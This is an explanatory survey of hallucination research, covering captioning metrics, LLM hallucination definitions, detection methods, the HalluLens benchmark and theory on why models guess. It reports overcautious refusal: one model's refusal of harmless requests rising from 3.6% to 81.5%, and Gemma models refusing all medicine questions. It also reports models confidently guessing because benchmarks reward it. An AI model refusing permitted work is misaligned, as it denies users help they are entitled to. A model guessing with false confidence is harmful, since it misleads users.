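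Guerreiro and colleagues also used low confidence to trigger a correction. They generated ten alternatives for each of 200 flagged translations by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that a quality model scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third. They concluded that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation, not from a deep defect in the model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct. Only 4 of 44 distinct examples were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long passages that occur often in the training data.

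These results come from one small translation model and a language pair with plenty of data. Other work looks inside the model for signs that it relies too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) tests this approach on real hallucinations. It is unclear whether low confidence is as good a warning in large language models, which now also translate. Recent benchmarks give little help. Bang and colleagues name translation as a task where output can contradict its input, but the three existing tests they recommend for such errors cover only summaries and question answering.

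### Objects that are not in the picture

A picture rules out more than a text does, because it can show that something is absent. An article that does not mention a friend leaves open whether there was one, but a photograph of the bare top of a chest of drawers shows that there is no mirror on it. Ji and colleagues therefore classify the caption "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it" as an intrinsic hallucination. A caption that mentions letters inside the closed drawers is extrinsic, because the photograph cannot show whether they exist.

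Naming an object that is absent or wrong is called object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the measure CHAIR to count it, in two versions:

- CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

A program looks for 80 kinds of object in the caption, treating words such as "puppy" as "dog". It compares the objects it finds with those that people labelled in the image or mentioned in their own captions. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. CHAIRₛ for this caption is 1.

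The survey's printed formula for CHAIRᵢ is wrong. It divides by the number of objects labelled in the image, but the survey's own explanation describes a share of the objects in the caption. Under the printed formula, the bench caption would score 1/2 if people had labelled two objects in the photograph and 1/10 if they had labelled ten, even though its error would be the same. Rohrbach and colleagues divide by the number of objects mentioned in the caption, and so does *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which still uses the measure.

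The older caption scores have the same weakness as BLEU and ROUGE. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, the caption with the hallucinated bench scored 0.87, while an accurate one without the bench scored 0.54. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions from the systems tested contained a hallucinated object.

Captions often mention benches and forks because these objects are common in the kinds of scenes shown. One system's caption for a plate of food included a fork that was not there. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Rohrbach and colleagues found that systems that hallucinated more tended to make the same errors a language model would make.

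Biten and colleagues blamed objects that systematically occur together in the training images. They altered the training data to make the combinations more even, which reduced hallucination without any change to the model. Xiao and Wang changed decoding instead. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial captions and extends the most probable ones. Their uncertainty-aware version subtracts a penalty:

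- score = log probability − λ × uncertainty

Suppose a partial caption ending in "and a fork" has a log probability of −2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, while one that stops at the broccoli has −2.3 and 0.5. Ordinary beam search ranks the caption with the fork higher because it has the higher log probability. Subtracting λ times the uncertainty, with λ at 0.5, gives scores of −2.75 and −2.55, so the caption without the fork ranks higher. The method also works for descriptions of data, but it cannot catch an error when the model's uncertainty is low.

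Ji helped to test whether larger pretrained models had solved the problem. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that about 10% of such models' captions still contained a hallucinated object. Further training to raise the CIDEr score often made this worse. This training raised VinVL Base's CIDEr score from 129.3 to 140.4, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 10.0% to 10.9%. For pictures of objects not covered in its caption training, the share rose from 21.2% to 32.1%. The survey's example of a hallucinated mirror also comes from this study, where another model added the mirror to its caption for a chest of drawers only after the CIDEr training.

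Dai and colleagues then hid every object word in the training captions and had the model fill them in using the image. This cut the share of captions with hallucinations from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. Hiding 15% of words at random cut it by only 1.7%, so the gain came from practising on objects. Dividing the image into smaller patches also helped, even with a model of about the same size.

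### Misread pictures in 2026

Recent tests put more weight on errors other than invented objects. CHAIR does not detect a wrong number, colour or position, because none of these adds an absent object. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct spatial arrangements from images, the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture, and only a few involved invented visual facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

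Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, some with images and some without. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to solve all four variants of a task on each of four tries. The prompts are based on questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on everyday pictures.

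Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, its answer contradicts the picture, so the error is an intrinsic hallucination under the survey's definition. But balancing how often objects appear together in the training data would probably not prevent this error, since the mugs really are in the picture.

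## Large language models and the changing definition, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 scheme assumed that a system had one task and a source for its output. Both assumptions often failed for large language models, because a single model could summarize an article, translate it and answer questions about its photographs, and people often gave it no source. Someone who asks a chatbot for a biography may supply only a name. Every sentence of the biography is extrinsic to that name, whether true or invented, so the category no longer helps to find errors.

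Ji and colleagues widened the definition of hallucination for large language models, in an added chapter dated January 2024, to include departures from world knowledge as well as from the source. They consider hallucination in these models mostly extrinsic. The wider definition drops the distinction between faithfulness and factuality that the survey's opening chapters still make.

### Checks with and without a reference

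One of the chapter's two kinds of measure compares the output with a reference, such as an encyclopedia or a database of facts. Models memorize common facts easily, so many test designers choose obscure ones, such as facts that rarely occur in training text. For long answers, the FActScore method splits the text into single claims and checks each one.

The other kind of check needs no reference. Some of these checks use the model's uncertainty, as the confidence score for translations does. Others ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. These need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

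*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, includes an example of how inconsistent answers can expose a guess. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. Consistency is a weaker guide when a model repeats the same mistake. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1.

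The broader test in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) does not support Ji and colleagues' claim that agreement checks are the more reliable of the two reference-free types. It compared 46 estimators of both types on four tasks. Each estimator's score is the chance that it gives a hallucinated answer higher uncertainty than a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most estimators were useful for short factual questions, but many were close to chance at detecting departures from a supplied document. For one model, answer length detected these departures better (0.75) than any of the estimators. The two estimators with the best balance of accuracy and stability both used token probabilities, and one also used repeated answers. The three models tested were small and dated from 2023, so the ranking may differ for current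 models.

### Remedies from 2022 and 2023

The chapter's remedies come from work on models that are now several generations old. Some of them improve the training data. For example, Llama 2's developers gave more weight to the most factual sources in its pretraining text, and the LIMA project fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the training objective. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training rewards the first model for outputs the second scores highly. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples and then used this method to produce InstructGPT. The hallucination rate on closed tasks, such as summarization, fell from 41% to 21%. Answers in closed tasks must come from supplied text, so the result does not show how much the method helps with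 questions asked without a source text.

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, but Ji and colleagues report that it does not consistently reduce hallucination. The user's question may not match the way the documents describe the subject, and the model may rely on knowledge stored in its parameters instead of what a document says. MixAlign addresses the mismatch by linking the conditions in the question to entries in the knowledge base, and it asks the user for clarification if the link remains uncertain. Context-aware decoding addresses the second problem by comparing each token's probability with and without the document and favouring tokens that the document makes more likely.

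Researchers at Harvard tried to make models more truthful by using information the models already held. A classifier that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could tell true statements from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy in answering questions. The team identified the attention heads (small components of the network) whose activations best separated true from false, then shifted those activations in the "true" direction at every token. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Llama, from 32.5% to 65.1% on the TruthfulQA benchmark. TruthfulQA counts a refusal as truthful, so the score alone does not show how many useful answers remained.

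Ji's own contribution was a self-reflection loop, which works at the level of text:

1. The model writes down background knowledge relevant to the question.
2. An evaluation scores how factual this knowledge is. If the score is too low, the model revises the text, and the scoring repeats until the result is satisfactory.
3. The model writes an answer, which goes through the same cycle of scoring and revision.
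4. An entailment check tests whether the answer addresses the question. If it does not, the process returns to step 1.

The loop needs no outside documents, but a misconception can remain after every round if the scorer has it too. CRITIC, another method in the chapter, reduces this risk by checking drafts with outside tools such as search engines.

### Rival schemes

Two other surveys had already proposed new categories in 2023. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Lei Huang of the Harbin Institute of Technology and colleagues, divides hallucinations into factuality hallucinations and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination may contradict known facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. It may also be a fabrication, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination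 departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the model's own reasoning. In an example of the last kind, a model correctly works out that 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead classify hallucinations by whether the output conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier output (which they call context) or established facts. The main difference is that they give self-contradiction its own category, while Huang's team treats it as a form of unfaithfulness.

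Huang's division remains in use. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 11 types, including omission, which van Deemter had found missing from the 2022 definitions. Their detector distinguished hallucinated from sound outputs with 89% accuracy on their own test set. It was much worse at recognizing two types of factual error, which it often classified as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of background knowledge, especially in small models. Checking a claim about the world requires the relevant facts, while a detector needs little outside knowledge to compare a summary with its article.

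### Training data as the new source

*HalluLens*, published in April 2025 by Bang and colleagues, with Ji as second author, returned to the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their meanings. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as any output inconsistent with the input, including content that the input neither supports nor contradicts. An extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data.

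Their main example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games of 2021. This answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. A popular misconception that the model learned from the web is not a hallucination either. The table applies three of the schemes to the same outputs.

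| Output | 2022 survey | Factuality and faithfulness scheme | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary gives 2021 where the article has 2019 | intrinsic | faithfulness | intrinsic |
| A summary adds a true statement about Chinese trials that the article does not mention | extrinsic | faithfulness | intrinsic |
| A model with no source describes a bookstore that does not exist | extrinsic | factuality | extrinsic |
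| A model with no source gives an outdated answer about the Olympics | extrinsic | factuality | not a hallucination |

The statement about Chinese trials moves from extrinsic to intrinsic, so rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from before and after 2025 may describe different errors.

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues fault the schemes of Huang and Zhang for merging hallucination with factuality. The 2024 chapter, which Bang, Ji and Pascale Fung helped write, had also merged the two. *HalluLens* cites the survey's journal version, which lacks that chapter. The argument for separating the two problems is that they need different remedies. Retrieval can correct an outdated answer. A model that would invent an answer because it lacks the knowledge should instead abstain, or decline to answer, which does not supply the missing facts.

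### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot check an output against it. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that nearly all advanced models have trained on it. Their PreciseWikiQA test draws 5,000 pages from a collection of good-quality articles, in equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty. A language model writes a short factual question about each page, and it writes new questions for every evaluation to make memorized answers less likely. In a sample, 97.2% of the automatically generated reference answers were correct.

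Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute for the training data. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but PreciseWikiQA marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the Wikipedia page. A model that repeats a false date from another website in its training data therefore fails the test, although it has not hallucinated by their definition. They also found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models much as the factuality test SimpleQA does, which takes about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia. Hallucination and factual error are different in theory, but the two tests measure nearly the same thing for short questions about stable facts.

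What the benchmark adds is a separate count of refusals. The share of correct answers depends on two rates:

- correct answers = (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − error rate among attempts)

GPT-4o refused 4.13% of the questions and got 45.15% of its attempts wrong, so it answered 52.59% of all questions correctly and about 43% incorrectly. Llama-3.1-405B refused 56.77% and got 26.84% of its attempts wrong, so it answered 31.62% of all questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. GPT-4o is more useful to someone who checks every answer, but Llama may be safer for someone who checks none, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

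Every refusal counts as a fault in this test because the questions come from Wikipedia. In a companion test, the questions are about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", so refusal is the correct response. When the names were made by recombining parts of real ones, GPT-4o treated 65.89% of them as real and Llama-3.1-405B treated 11.48% as real. A low rate does not always show that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. The Gemma models, for example, did well on nonexistent medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, including real ones.

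### A lower bound for some facts

The 2024 chapter left open whether hallucination has a lower bound. Kalai and colleagues gave a partial answer for base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. They started from an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Their test mixes valid statements and random errors half and half, and classifies a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The proof connects mistakes on this test to mistakes in generated text:

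- generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. The ratio is small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. For facts of this kind, the error rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Facts that appear once indicate how many others do not appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

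- error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With N = 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With a thousand examples, the correction for N exceeds 100%, so the bound is negative and has no effect.

The result assumes that the training data contain no errors. Under that assumption, a false statement contradicts both the world and the training data, so the bound holds for both the 2024 and 2025 definitions of hallucination. Real training data contain errors, so a statement can contradict one without contradicting the other, and the definitions differ again. The bound also has little to do with summaries, where the source supplies the facts, so it does not give the limits for each task that Ji and colleagues had asked about.

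Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, however large its training set. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The result holds because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the proof assumes that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala had, under its basic assumptions, left open the possibility that more training data could prevent hallucination.

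That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a calculator can produce correct sums that no training text contains. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it looks up fixed answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise responds "I don't know." They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model.

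### Tests that reward guessing

If a model can simply decline, its continued guessing needs another explanation. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and a scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. (Their paper gives the penalty as 2 here, which does not fit the formula.)

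This rule can reverse the ranking of models in the PreciseWikiQA results. Without a penalty, GPT-4o scores about 53 points per 100 questions and Llama-3.1-405B about 32. With a threshold of 50%, each mistake subtracts one point, and the scores become about 9 and 20. The models' instructions didn't mention a penalty, so their answers might have been different under the new rule. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the threshold. They want this in mainstream tests of coding and mathematics as well as in special hallucination tests, which developers have less reason to optimize for.

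### Abstention in newer models

Several later studies use the HalluLens tests, including *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) and *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), which applies them to models that generate text by diffusion instead of one token at a time. These studies make the same assumption about Wikipedia. They also use different models as judges, so their scores are hard to compare.

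*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results for two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. On questions about invented businesses, events and products, the smaller model abstained 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0% for its predecessor. The models made no such progress on short questions about real things. The larger model answered 59.6% of all PreciseWikiQA questions wrongly, compared with 54.0% for the previous version, and refused slightly less often. The models evidently learned to reject invented subjects without learning to recognize which facts about real subjects they lacked.

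Training also made the models refuse requests they should have answered. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% after the final stages of training. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, but far too few to explain the rise. Refusal rates also vary widely among commercial models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, found rates ranging from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini.

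Models may be able to abstain more selectively. The Apertus team trained a classifier to detect hallucinations from the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it scored 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. As in the Harvard experiment, the activations seem to contain signs of hallucination that do not appear in the model's answers.
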